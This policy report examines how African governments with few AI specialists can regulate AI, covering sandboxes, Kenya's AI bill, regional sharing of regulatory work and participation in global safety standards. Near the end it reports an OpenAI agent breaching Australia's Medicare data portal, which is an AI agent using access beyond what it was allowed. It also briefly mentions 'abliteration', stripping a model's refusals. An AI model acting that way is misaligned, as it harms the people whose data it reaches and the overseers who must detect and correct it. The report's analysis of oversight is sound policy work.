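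In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. Musoni would test products against existing law, which would let officials see where that law fails before Parliament changes it. Supervising eight firms for one day a week each would take nearly two people, and a lawyer and a coordinator would bring the team to about four. A sandbox would also suit the random lending trial that could settle the phone lender's case.

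But sandboxes are voluntary, and a lender that suspects its model is unfair has little reason to join one. TechTrends adds that economically important systems soon stop being experimental, after which the regulator no longer observes them. Kenya's bill would make breaking a sandbox's conditions a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, which would discourage the small firms the scheme is meant for. The OECD reports that Senegal's planned sandbox is not yet operating.

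Chowdhury and Das argue that a borrowed structure needs foundations, and their account of Bangladesh suggests three: permanent officials instead of staff on loan from other agencies, government databases that can exchange records, and one funded regulator that starts with a few sectors. Bangladesh could make the dozen posts they expect at its data authority permanent, and give four of them to engineers, without needing more people than it already plans to use. Building these foundations first would help every later law, but in the meantime it would protect nobody from an unfair lender or a fake video.

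| Option | Rough number of staff | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's AI bill in full | 40 or more | Harms to the country as a whole |
| Rules for three sectors | 10 | Hiring, schools, social media, deepfakes |
| Sandbox for eight firms | 4 | Products already on the market |
| Permanent staff and linked data | 12 | All enforcement until the work is finished |

A government with five specialists could start with lending rules at the central bank and have the same people supervise a small sandbox. If it has fewer than five, permanent posts probably matter more than any new rule.

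### Is an unenforced law worse than none?

An unenforced law can do harm. Honest companies pay for assessments that their rivals skip. TechTrends expects understaffed regulators to enforce selectively, acting on cases that attract attention or political pressure, and companies to focus only on what someone monitors. Where the penalties include prison, selective enforcement lets officials punish a critic who happens to use AI. A new law can also weaken an old one, because a company faced with two registers may join neither. In Kenya, the data protection authority plans to register AI systems, while the bill provides a separate register for high-risk ones. Kambua wants the data protection authority to clarify who does what.

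One argument for new laws is that courts and citizens can use a statute before a regulator exists. Five organisations took Worldcoin to court in Kenya, and six applicants won a ruling against Meta in Lagos, though both cases rested on data protection acts that already had an authority. People can sometimes go to court without any AI statute by relying on constitutional rights. iAfrica reported that on 6 February Kenya's High Court issued an order on an urgent petition, which argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened the rights to privacy and equality. However, judges don't have engineers to test AI systems.

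The reply holds only for clauses that are complete without further action by an official, and most of the central clauses in Kenya's bill require such action.

| Clause in Kenya's bill | Usable before a Commissioner takes office? |
|---|---|
| Ban on systems that pose severe threats | No; the Commissioner must first classify them |
| Risk assessment for high-risk systems | Hardly; the class and the procedure both need further rules |
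| Telling people what a system does and how automated it is | Probably |
| Human intervention in automated decisions | Probably |
| Ban on harmful fakes of a person's face or voice | Yes; police and prosecutors can act |

Since the bill works mainly through criminal offences, the trader would also have to persuade a prosecutor to take her case, and the prosecutor would have to meet the criminal standard of proof. A right to sue the lender for damages would help her more. So would a rule requiring the lender to show how it reached its decision, because the lender holds the evidence.

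An unenforced law is worse than none when it puts costs on companies that obey, leaves its main terms to a regulator that isn't in place, and makes a working regulator's mandate unclear. Kenya's bill would have risked all three in its first years. The committee's answer, to wait for a national policy, avoids this damage, but the 2027 election may come before any rule on synthetic political content. Kenya at least has a draft policy, though South Africa's example suggests that the wait can last years.

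Parliament could shorten the wait by passing the clauses that need no Commissioner, starting with those on harmful fakes and human review, and leaving the rest of the bill until there is money for the office. Nyamu's bill already lets the Commissioner delegate powers to other statutory regulators, but only after someone holds the post. A better clause would give the powers to the central bank and the data protection authority from the first day, and transfer them to a Commissioner only once the office has staff.

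## Do differing national rules fragment Africa's market, and can regional bodies share the work?

Regulatory fragmentation occurs when a company that sells one product in several countries has to meet different rules in each, or prove the same thing to each regulator separately. Few if any African AI laws are in force, but Africa's AI market is already fragmented because national rules on personal data differ. Separate AI laws in each country would fragment it further.

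### One product in four countries

A small company in Nairobi might sell the same credit-scoring tool to lenders in Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and Botswana. The lenders would send applicants' details to the company's servers in Nairobi and get back a score.

| Country | Sending personal data abroad | Registration and assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Needs a licence or permit; the destination must protect data adequately | Licences for companies that handle personal data; foreign companies need an accredited local representative |
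| Nigeria | Forbidden unless a listed ground applies | Registration for many companies; an impact assessment filed with the regulator for transfers abroad |
| Kenya | Allowed on conditions; data of strategic interest to the state must be processed in Kenya | Registration for many companies; an impact assessment before risky uses |
| Botswana | Needs an adequacy decision, safeguards or a legal exception; a full copy stays in the country | No general registration |

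Egypt has the most demanding rules for foreign companies. Tech Hive Advisory's *Review of Egypt's Executive Regulation for the Personal Data Protection Law* reports that a licence to transfer data abroad costs half as much as the standard licence, and Baker McKenzie says companies had until 1 November 2026 to comply. In Nigeria, Adeola Oyinlade & Co's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Under Nigeria's NDPA* describes transfers as "prohibited by default", and Mondaq's *Moving Personal Data Across Borders* adds that the central bank separately restricts data tied to customers' bank verification numbers. Kenya's local processing rule, which Morrison Foerster's *Africa and the Near East* (2022) describes, probably doesn't cover loan applications. A legal guide on Mondaq says lenders in Botswana would have to keep a second copy of everything they send abroad.

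Official fees can be tiny. Mondaq's *Navigating Data Compliance* lists a fee of ₦10,000, about $7, for a Nigerian organisation that handles a few hundred people's data. Staff time costs far more. Suppose the Nairobi company needs 30 working days per country: 20 to describe and test the tool, and 10 for local forms and legal advice. Four countries would take 120 days. If the other three regulators accepted the first country's description and tests, the total would be 60 days (20 + 4 × 10). At $150 a day, adding Botswana would cost $4,500 if the company had to repeat the description and tests, and $1,500 if it didn't. If Botswana's lenders brought in $3,000 a year, the company would lose money there in its first year unless the regulators shared the work.

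A $4,500 expense is negligible for Microsoft, so fragmentation hurts small African suppliers more than the foreign companies that regulators find hardest to control. Egypt's demand for a local representative has the same drawback. It gives the regulator leverage over a company in California, but a start-up in Nairobi also has to pay for an agent in Egypt.

### When African outputs reach Europe

African companies with European customers must also consider the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines what the Act means for organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. It compares the Act with each country's laws and policy documents, then applies the same invented business scenarios to all four countries. The study included no interviews or contracts, so it clarifies what the law requires of African organisations but can't show how many it affects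 or what compliance costs them.

The Act covers organisations outside the EU if an AI system's output "is used in the Union". A credit score that the Nairobi company produces for a lender in Frankfurt could therefore bring it under the Act, even though its staff and servers are in Kenya. An organisation's duties depend largely on whether it is a provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, or a deployer, which uses a system in its work.

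| Scenario | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| An African company scores borrowers for an EU bank | Probably the provider of a high-risk system |
| An African bank uses a European supplier's tool, only in Africa | Usually outside the Act, though the supplier may pass on restrictions by contract |
| An African company labels data or tests models for an EU developer | Not automatically a provider, but it may have to agree in writing to supply information and help |
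| A multinational shares one system with its African subsidiaries | Depends on who controls the system and whether an EU office uses the outputs |

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its training and test data, write technical documentation and keep logs. It also has to make the system accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. A company that puts its own name on someone else's system, or changes it substantially, can acquire these duties. Two companies can divide the work by contract, but the law still determines which of them is the provider.

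The study gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, including for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The Nairobi company therefore has another year to prepare, though European customers could write the Act's requirements into contracts sooner.

Okoro and Radeljić suggest seven steps for each AI system: map its links to the EU, list it in an inventory, classify the organisation's role and the system's risk, put someone in charge, tighten contracts, keep evidence, and monitor the system in use. For a start-up, most of this could fit in a spreadsheet and a folder of test results. The hardest question is what counts as "use" in Europe. The Act gives no detailed test, so it is unclear whether the duties apply when a manager in Paris only sees African scores on a company dashboard. Okoro and Radeljić think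 that having a human reviewer in Europe doesn't necessarily exempt a score from the Act, since the score may still inform the decision.

The analysis under EU law was the same in all four countries, and only the domestic rules that could help a company prepare differed. This suggests that regulators in Lagos and Cairo could align their requirements by agreeing to accept the evidence a company has already assembled for a German bank. But this would help only companies with European customers, and it would mean adopting the EU's priorities, including its decision to leave fraud detection off the high-risk list. Okoro and Radeljić want African regulators to identify what their existing rules already require on matters that every system raises, such as inventories, impact assessments and incidents, instead of copying the Act. That would also help within each country, where a bank may assess privacy,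 operational risk and cybersecurity separately for different regulators.

### Treaties that are meant to align the rules

African governments have several instruments for bringing their rules closer together.

| Instrument | Legal force | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention (2014) | Binds states that ratify it | In force since June 2023; about 20 of 55 states have ratified |
| African Union Data Policy Framework (2022) | None; it guides national policy | In use as guidance |
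| Protocol on Digital Trade (2024) | Will bind states that ratify it | Needs 22 ratifications; apparently not yet in force |
| East African AI strategy | None expected | Draft before ministers in November 2026 |

The Malabo Convention covers electronic commerce, personal data, cybercrime and cybersecurity. It took effect after Mauritania became the fifteenth state to ratify it, according to Data Protection Africa's *AU's Malabo Convention set to enter force after nine years* (2023). EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* notes that the fifteen included none of the continent's most powerful states, naming Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia. Some governments have signed without ratifying. Benin, for example, signed in January 2015 and had still not ratified in July 2024, according to the African Union's official list (2024). The Youth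 Democracy Cohort, a campaign group, puts the number of ratifications at 20 for 2026.

Kenya's Cabinet approved joining the Malabo Convention in September 2025 (Otieno, 2025, *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance*). Joining would bring a large technology market into the convention, but it would not give the Nairobi company a single procedure, because each state that ratifies still writes its own law and runs its own data protection authority.

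The Protocol on Digital Trade could do more. It is part of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), the agreement meant to create a single African market. According to Biometric Update's *AU Protocol on Digital Trade expected to boost DPI in Africa*, African leaders adopted the protocol's eight annexes in February 2025, on subjects including data transfers, digital identity, payments, and technologies such as AI. IISD's *The AfCFTA Digital Protocol* notes that the protocol also provides for a committee on digital trade and for settling disputes, so one government could formally challenge another's restrictions. But under the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade*, only states that have ratified have these rights, and only once the protocol is in force for them.

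At a forum in Lagos in July 2026, governments again promised to speed up ratification, according to Biometric Update's *African nations recommit to operationalize AfCFTA digital single market framework*. Their record is mixed, since the Malabo Convention took nine years to enter into force while the AfCFTA agreement took 14 months, from March 2018 to May 2019, by the dates in the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026). Trade ministers can evidently move quickly when they expect economic gains.

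Countries that ratify the protocol would also have legal work to do at home. Abdulquadir's master's thesis (2026) examines how the protocol's annex on data transfers interacts with the laws of Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Cross-Border Data Flows in Africa* (2025) looks for ways to make national rules work together without becoming identical. Agreements with countries outside Africa make this harder. CIPIT's *Cross-Border Data Flows in Africa* (2024) examines Kenya's trade agreement with Britain and its negotiations with the United States alongside African agreements.

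Regional economic communities, such as the East African Community and ECOWAS in West Africa, are smaller than the African Union and may agree more easily. ECOWAS adopted a common act on personal data in 2010, long before the African Union's Malabo Convention took effect. But some countries belong to more than one community. Tanzania is in both the East African and the southern African communities, so if each wrote its own AI rules, a company in Dar es Salaam might have to follow both.

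### Three ways to share scarce staff

Even if countries had identical laws, each would still need people to apply them. Governments could share that work through a common testing centre, mutual recognition or regulatory reliance.

A shared testing centre would examine AI systems for several countries, whose regulators would decide what to do with the results. If six small countries each had enough work for half an engineer, each would have to hire a full-time engineer or have none. Together they would need three, and when one left, two would still know how the tests work.

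A centre in Nairobi would have no legal right to demand a lender's records in Botswana, so Botswana's regulator would have to obtain them. Sending them to Nairobi would be a transfer of personal data abroad, subject to the same rules that burden the companies. The centre could avoid that transfer by sending its test to Botswana. For the paired-language test of a lender's model, local staff would submit the applications and return only the totals. This would take one trained person in each country instead of a team.

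Under mutual recognition, approval in one country counts automatically in the others. This would save companies the most work, but each country's borrowers would depend on the weakest regulator in the group, because a company with a doubtful product would apply there. The EU supports mutual recognition with common laws and a court that can enforce them, but Africa has no equivalent for AI.

Regulatory reliance means that a regulator uses another's assessment in place of its own but keeps the final decision. Nigeria's consumer commission could accept Kenya's finding that a scoring tool keeps proper logs and records its model versions, since those facts are the same in both countries. The commission would still have to test whether the tool treats Hausa speakers fairly. Reliance fits AI better than full recognition does because a language model can work well in one language and badly in another,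 whereas a medicine has the same contents everywhere.

### What joint medicine reviews achieved

African medicines regulators have used joint reviews and reliance for more than a decade. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results, drawing on 19 studies and reports.

The East African Community began its medicines regulation scheme in 2012 and gave each of four national agencies a speciality. Tanzania leads on evaluating medicines, Uganda on factory inspections, Rwanda on information systems and Kenya on quality management (Sithole and colleagues, 2024, *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*). A manufacturer applies to Tanzania's agency, which makes a first review and presents it to assessors from all the countries. After the assessors issue a joint recommendation, the manufacturer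 applies and pays in each country where it wants to sell.

The median time for a joint review fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, while yearly applications rose from 9 to 44. National registration after a recommendation took a median of seven months, against a target of three. Adding the two medians gives a rough estimate, which suggests that nearly half of the wait came after the joint review ended. *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* (Ngum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scheme reviewed roughly 202 products and recommended 107 over about ten years.

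The southern African scheme, ZaZiBoNa, had a similar problem. It produced a joint recommendation for only $2,768, but countries had registered 152 of 235 products by the time of the evaluation. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices* attributes part of the delay to ZaZiBoNa's lack of legal authority, which led national agencies to send questions to the same manufacturer at different times.

These schemes probably sped up reviews, but Niyibizi and colleagues caution that national reforms and support from the World Health Organization (WHO) came at the same time, so it is hard to establish cause. Their review also covered only English sources and did not grade their quality. The finding about slow national registration is more reliable because it measures a delay within the process and doesn't depend on estimating what would have happened otherwise.

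Inspections of medicine factories show why small states want to share regulatory work. Burundi has two inspectors and South Sudan three, while mainland Tanzania has 92, about half of the total at the participating agencies (Mashingia et al., 2025, *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)*). A shared AI centre would probably be just as uneven, with Kenya supplying most of the engineers. Its members would need to decide early who pays the engineers.

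East African assessors at first travelled to Copenhagen to work beside WHO's experts, but the scheme found this unsustainable and moved the sessions to the region. An AI centre that depended on trips to a foreign safety institute could face the same problem when a grant ended.

### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union built on these schemes with the African Medicines Agency, which began work in Kigali in October 2025. Its history gives some idea of how long a continental AI body might take. The AU adopted the agency's treaty in February 2019, and it came into force in November 2021, according to *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*, a page from the EU's medicines regulator, EMA. The technical committees started only on 26 October 2026, as allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026) reports, almost eight years after the AU adopted the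 treaty.

Nigeria became the 34th state to ratify the African Medicines Agency treaty in October 2026 (Obinna, 2026, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*). South Africa, one of the continent's stronger regulators, had not ratified it by July. Regional bodies generally have this weakness, because the states with the most expertise to lend have the least need to join.

The African Medicines Agency coordinates national regulators and doesn't replace them. In The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026), its director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, writes that repeated national procedures slow manufacturers down, raise their costs and delay patients' access to medicines. She tells Adepoju (2026), in *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*, that the agency leaves ordinary antibiotics to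 national regulators and concentrates on vaccines, complex products and others important to public health. A regional AI body could divide its work in the same way, testing widely used models and leaving a single lender's scoring tool to the national central bank.

Darko also says, "AMA is only as strong as its agencies." AMA's first partners are the regulators that WHO has rated at maturity level three, the second-highest grade. AI regulators have no such grade, and the readiness indices a government might consult to find a trustworthy partner largely reward published policies. For now, regulators would do better to rely on individual tests than on each other's reputations. If Kenya's data protection authority published its test data, method and results, a specialist in Abuja could check them in a few days.

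National regulators can be slow to act on joint findings, and this delay needs a legal remedy. Members of a shared scheme could agree that a joint finding takes effect after 90 days unless the national regulator objects and gives reasons. Each regulator would keep the final decision but could no longer hold up a finding by not deciding.

### Shared regulators in the Caribbean

Five very small Caribbean states, with only about half a million people between them, have gone further. Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines set up the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority by treaty in 2000. The shared authority employs the specialists, evaluates licence applications and advises governments. Each country keeps a small national commission that deals with companies and the public, and its own minister grants the licences.

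That division of work would suit AI oversight in a group of small African or Pacific states, because the few available engineers could work in one office while citizens could still complain in their own country. The Caribbean countries had advantages that few neighbouring African countries share, since they already had a common currency and closely related legal systems. They also chose a sector in which operators need a licence, which gives the national commissions power over companies. An AI regulator may lack that power.

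### Is variety worth keeping?

Some differences between national rules have good reasons. *Establishment of the African Medicines Agency* (Ncube, Dube and Ward, 2021) traces differences in medicines regulation partly to disease burdens, vulnerable populations, costs and the degree of risk that a country accepts. Countries also have good reasons to regulate AI differently. Kenya, which votes in 2027, has more urgent reasons to regulate synthetic political content than a country with no election soon. Rwanda's caution about who controls data comes from its history.

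Separate laws also let governments learn from each other. Nobody knows yet which AI rules work in countries with few specialists, and a single continental law could spread one mistake to 55 states. It would also make lobbying easier, because a supplier that wanted a weak clause would have to persuade only the body that drafts the common text. Google already has an agreement with the African Union Commission that covers policy.

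Governments can learn from each other's rules only if somebody compares the results, and African regulators publish little about the tests they run or which of their orders companies obey. Until they publish more, differing rules are mostly a disadvantage. They also leave small states to bargain alone with foreign companies.

National differences are much easier to justify in decisions than in paperwork. Governments may reasonably disagree about whether to ban facial recognition or how large a fine should be, but Botswana or Nigeria would probably gain little from having its own form for describing the same credit-scoring tool. Data protection authorities could agree on a common impact assessment form, list of test results and way of recording model versions without waiting for a treaty, since their network already meets every year. Okolo and colleagues list both regional coordination and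 institutional capacity as requirements for effective governance. A shared form would cost little, but each country would still need someone who can read it critically.

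## What does thin capacity mean for global AI safety standards?

African data protection authorities could agree on a common assessment form, but specialists elsewhere write most of the safety tests and technical standards it would refer to. Few African governments can spare people to help write them, and their absence can make the standards worse for Africa. It is harder to say whether their absence also makes the rest of the world less safe, because only a few countries build the most capable models.

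### Who takes part

The committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 writes the main international technical standards for AI. Its members are national standards bodies. Participating members vote on drafts, while observers mainly follow the work. Several African bodies belong to the committee, but experts settle most of the wording in working groups over two or three years, before the vote on a finished draft. The experts' employers, often large technology companies, pay for their time. If following one project takes an engineer 15 days a year, following ten takes 150 days, which is most of a full-time job. A ministry with only one machine-learning specialist is unlikely to assign her to that work.

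Kenya is the only African member of the AI safety institutes' testing network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* lists the other members as of August 2025: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All nine had a dedicated institute, while Kenya took part through its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo. No African country had such an institute, so the Kenyan team that wrote fraud tasks for the network's July 2025 test of AI agents was probably a small group in an existing body.

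Africa is better represented at the United Nations. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, count eight Africans among the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, or 20 percent, slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population. But the members serve as individuals, so African researchers can contribute to the panel while their governments have no vote on it. Every UN member can join the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it makes no binding rules. Tombe and Kilungu add that the UN has not created the mechanism for exchanging knowledge and technology that its members called for in the Global Digital Compact.

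*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, January 2026) defines the "Global Majority" as countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic and social marginalisation. It reports that none of these countries were among the 16 that had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international treaty on AI, by July 2025. Some may have signed since. Egypt is the only African country it lists as adhering to the OECD's AI principles.

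Whether a country signs an agreement is a poor measure of its influence. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty but had not signed it. Egypt adheres to the OECD's principles without belonging to the OECD. Okolo and Raji discuss the OECD's and UNESCO's principles under the heading of standards bodies, although neither set of principles includes instructions for testing a model.

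Their proposals deal with the technical work more directly. They want Global Majority countries to form working groups on how AI standards would apply in places with poor internet connections, and to fund travel and local research so that their experts can take part. They also want rotating leadership in international forums. The working groups are the most practical idea because a few engineers could produce a usable proposal. A rotating chair could overload a ministry that has nobody to prepare the meetings.

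### What Sierra Leone signed

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted government leaders and AI companies in Paris, where several of them signed a declaration known as the Paris Call. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news agency report, named six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain the difference. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) records that the US Treasury Secretary also attended, but neither list includes the United States.

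Sierra Leone is the only African signatory. Kenya has not signed, though it belongs to the testing network. Sierra Leone was not on the OECD's April 2026 list of countries with an AI strategy, and no company there builds frontier models. Most of the commitments therefore concern work that other countries will do.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, with a public repository. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories also commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" is useful to small states because a country like Sierra Leone could recognise a standard written in London instead of writing its own.

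The repository could help even more, since an official in Freetown could look up test results for a model used by local banks instead of paying for tests. But the framework focuses on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so the results are unlikely to show how a model answers in Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language. Foreign tests also often transfer poorly to African conditions.

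Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks effective enforcement. This is a fair criticism, since the text sets no penalties or deadlines. Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, has called for stronger cooperation on frontier AI security and a greater African voice in global governance, according to his office (*Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*).

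| Forum | What it produces | African participation |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Technical standards | Several national standards bodies |
| Testing network | Shared evaluation methods | Kenya |
| UN scientific panel | Assessments of the evidence | Eight of 40 experts |
| UN dialogue | Discussion between governments | Open to every UN member |
| Council of Europe convention | A binding treaty | None by July 2025 |
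| Paris Call | Voluntary commitments | Sierra Leone |

### Why capacity in these states may matter little

Companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, build nearly all frontier models. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa produces less than 0.5 percent of the world's machine-learning and large language models. If a developer loses control of a model during training, the failure starts on the developer's own computers. A regulator in Lusaka has no access to those computers and may learn of the failure from the news.

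Money for preventing the worst disasters should therefore go to institutes that can get access inside the companies. The Paris Call fits this view. In it, developers promise to keep the means to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", and only each developer and its home government can check that. Having sixty more governments test the same model for knowledge of pathogens would add little.

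The argument is sound for accidents inside a laboratory but weaker for misuse, because an attacker can work from almost anywhere once a model is available. Economists call some kinds of protection weakest-link goods, such as a sea wall, which protects an island only as well as its lowest section. Suppose nine countries each catch 90 percent of the people who try to use AI for a serious attack, and one country catches 30 percent. Police catch 84 percent overall if attackers are spread evenly and stay at home, but only 30 percent if they all move to the weakest country.

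The developer's own safeguards, which apply in every country, change the result. Let *N* be the number of attempts, *d* the share that the safeguards stop, and *p* the share of the rest that local police stop. The number of attempts that succeed is

N × (1 − d) × (1 − p)

For 1,000 attempts, this gives:

| | Police stop 30 percent | Police stop 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop 99 percent | 7 succeed | 1 succeeds |
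| Attackers have removed the safeguards | 700 succeed | 100 succeed |

Better policing prevents six attacks when a model's safeguards work and 600 when they don't. Local capacity therefore matters most for models that anyone can download and alter, because users can remove the safeguards. The developers who signed the Paris Call acknowledge this danger and mention "abliteration", or editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

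These figures depend on attackers moving, and probably most of them don't. Criminals usually stay where they have friends, money and a language they speak. Rich countries also miss many attackers. The weak-link argument is strongest for a small number of determined groups.

### Where weak oversight could affect other countries

Most of the evidence of AI misuse in Africa concerns fraud and propaganda. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* describes Ghanaian fraudsters who use deepfakes to pose as relatives in mobile-money scams. It also cites a group that archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist organisations, but that total isn't specific to Africa. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, a figure that does not show how many involved AI or did any damage.

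The Ghanaian election case shows that AI companies currently do the policing. OpenAI found that a self-described youth organisation was using ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts, and banned its accounts. OpenAI could do this because the group used its service. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computer, Ghana's authorities would have had to detect the operation themselves.

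Better policing also has risks, because some governments misuse AI themselves and could use tools for finding dangerous users to find their critics. Tombe and Kilungu describe Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024, when networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags and used AI-generated pictures of demonstrators with Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling. The government also shut down the internet.

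Companies may also try products first where rules are weak, as Worldcoin may have done with iris scanning in Kenya. Its operators described the first phase as field testing or machine learning. Weapons are a graver example. Tombe and Kilungu write that forces linked to Libya's government used a fully autonomous drone, the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against rival fighters in 2020. Analysts dispute whether the drones chose targets without human control, and Libya was at war, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary product regulation. Other countries can still benefit from an early trial if someone records the failures, but a thinly staffed regulator often won't.

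Data centres could give African governments direct power over frontier AI, because a state can inspect a building on its territory, license its operator and cut off its electricity. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme in Kenya in 2024, but Africa has only about 2 percent of the world's data centres and less than 1 percent of its supercomputers. If a company wanted to train a frontier model there, the host government would need to write inspection rights into the operator's licence before construction and have specialists to carry out the inspections. It could borrow the specialists from the testing network, but it would have to establish the legal rights itself.

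African countries' votes matter more than their computing capacity in setting global AI safety standards. They hold 54 of the UN's 193 seats, so if a General Assembly decision needed a two-thirds majority and every country voted, they could block it with 11 other states. An agreement would not work without the United States and China, so African votes mainly affect its legitimacy and wording. A delegation without a technical adviser may struggle to judge a clause on evaluation and may rely on the advice of an ally, which could be the home government of the companies the clause would bind.

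### Australia's late warning

Weak capacity may also leave incidents unreported, and other countries would then get no warning. Australia is a useful test case because it has money and specialists and belongs to the testing network.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

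A shortage of specialists does not seem to be the main reason governments miss such incidents. Australia has evaluators in Canberra, but it apparently learned of this one only because someone told it, much as EU officials learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. More evaluators would not have helped, because they examine models before release and do not watch what a company's agents do on other people's computers. A legal duty to notify the affected government would have helped more.

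A government still needs capacity after a warning arrives, because someone has to find out which records the agent read, whether it kept copies, and whether it left a way back in. Australia can hire people to do that, and it can plausibly threaten the company with new legislation. A small country has less leverage because the company could leave. An agency that checks its own access logs might catch an intruder without outside help, but many lower-resource governments would struggle to staff that work around the clock.

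Australia is only one case, and nobody can count the breaches that companies never disclose. So the case doesn't show whether African governments receive warnings later than rich ones do, or receive none at all.

The Paris Call, which OpenAI signed, leaves this gap open. Its signatories recognise the value of better reporting between companies and governments and agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they do not promise that a developer will warn the country where the damage occurred. A stricter rule could require a developer that learns its system has entered a computer abroad to tell that country's cybersecurity team within 72 hours, the limit that EU data protection law sets for reporting breaches to a regulator. Some African countries already have computer incident response teams that could receive these warnings.

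### A global framework within a year

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Negotiating it that quickly would strain governments with few specialists, even before they had any rules to apply.

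If the negotiators split into four working groups that each meet 20 days a year, and each meeting day needs a day of preparation, one delegation would need 160 working days. A ministry with two AI specialists has about 440 days of their time a year, so the talks would take more than a third of it. African governments could reduce the load by negotiating through the African Union (AU), with a few countries following each group and reporting to the rest. But they would first have to agree on a position, which took the AU several years for its continental AI strategy.

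The duties in the final text matter more than the talks. Some duties would suit a small state, while others would require staff it can't hire.

| Possible duty | What a small state would need | Help available from others |
|---|---|---|
| Receive incident warnings | One or two people on call | A regional team could cover nights |
| Require companies to report incidents | A law and a drafter for some weeks | A model clause from the AU |
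| Report local incidents | Someone who can tell an AI failure from an ordinary computer fault | Training and a common form |
| Evaluate frontier models | Dozens of specialists and deep access | Results from the testing network |

A sensible framework would ask every state to do the first three and only states that host developers to do the fourth. Nuclear safeguards already vary in this way, because countries with very little nuclear material can sign a simpler agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

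The International Health Regulations of 2005 required every government to build the capacity to detect and report outbreaks by 2012, but many needed extensions. Adopting a treaty does not end a country's shortage of laboratories and trained staff, and adopting a global AI safety standard would not end a shortage of AI evaluators.

If independent overseers relied on experts lent by governments, nearly all of those experts would come from countries with institutes. A common budget could pay for African staff, but it could also draw the few available engineers away from Nairobi or Accra. Short placements would do less damage, because staff would return with experience their own regulators need.

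Tombe and Kilungu argue that global governance is necessary but not sufficient, since people experience AI's harms locally and need national institutions to remedy them. They recommend national oversight mechanisms, AI cooperation between countries of the Global South, and AU participation in UN talks on lethal weapons. The UN framework could support national oversight by paying for staff. Without that money, governments may announce another office without staffing it.

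### An African agenda and the charge of luxury

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* gives the fullest African answer to what the continent should do about AI safety. Its 25 contributors, most of them at African institutions, define safety broadly to include disinformation, unreliable products, job losses and electronic waste as well as advanced AI. They report that only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. That evidence ends in November 2023 and includes work by non-state groups, so it is out of date and overstates what governments were doing.

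They propose five measures:

- a policy approach that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first;
- an African AI safety institute to test locally developed models, study regional risks and seek enough computing to evaluate frontier models;
- public education about AI;
- an early warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
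- a yearly AU forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years, that would also bargain with technology companies.

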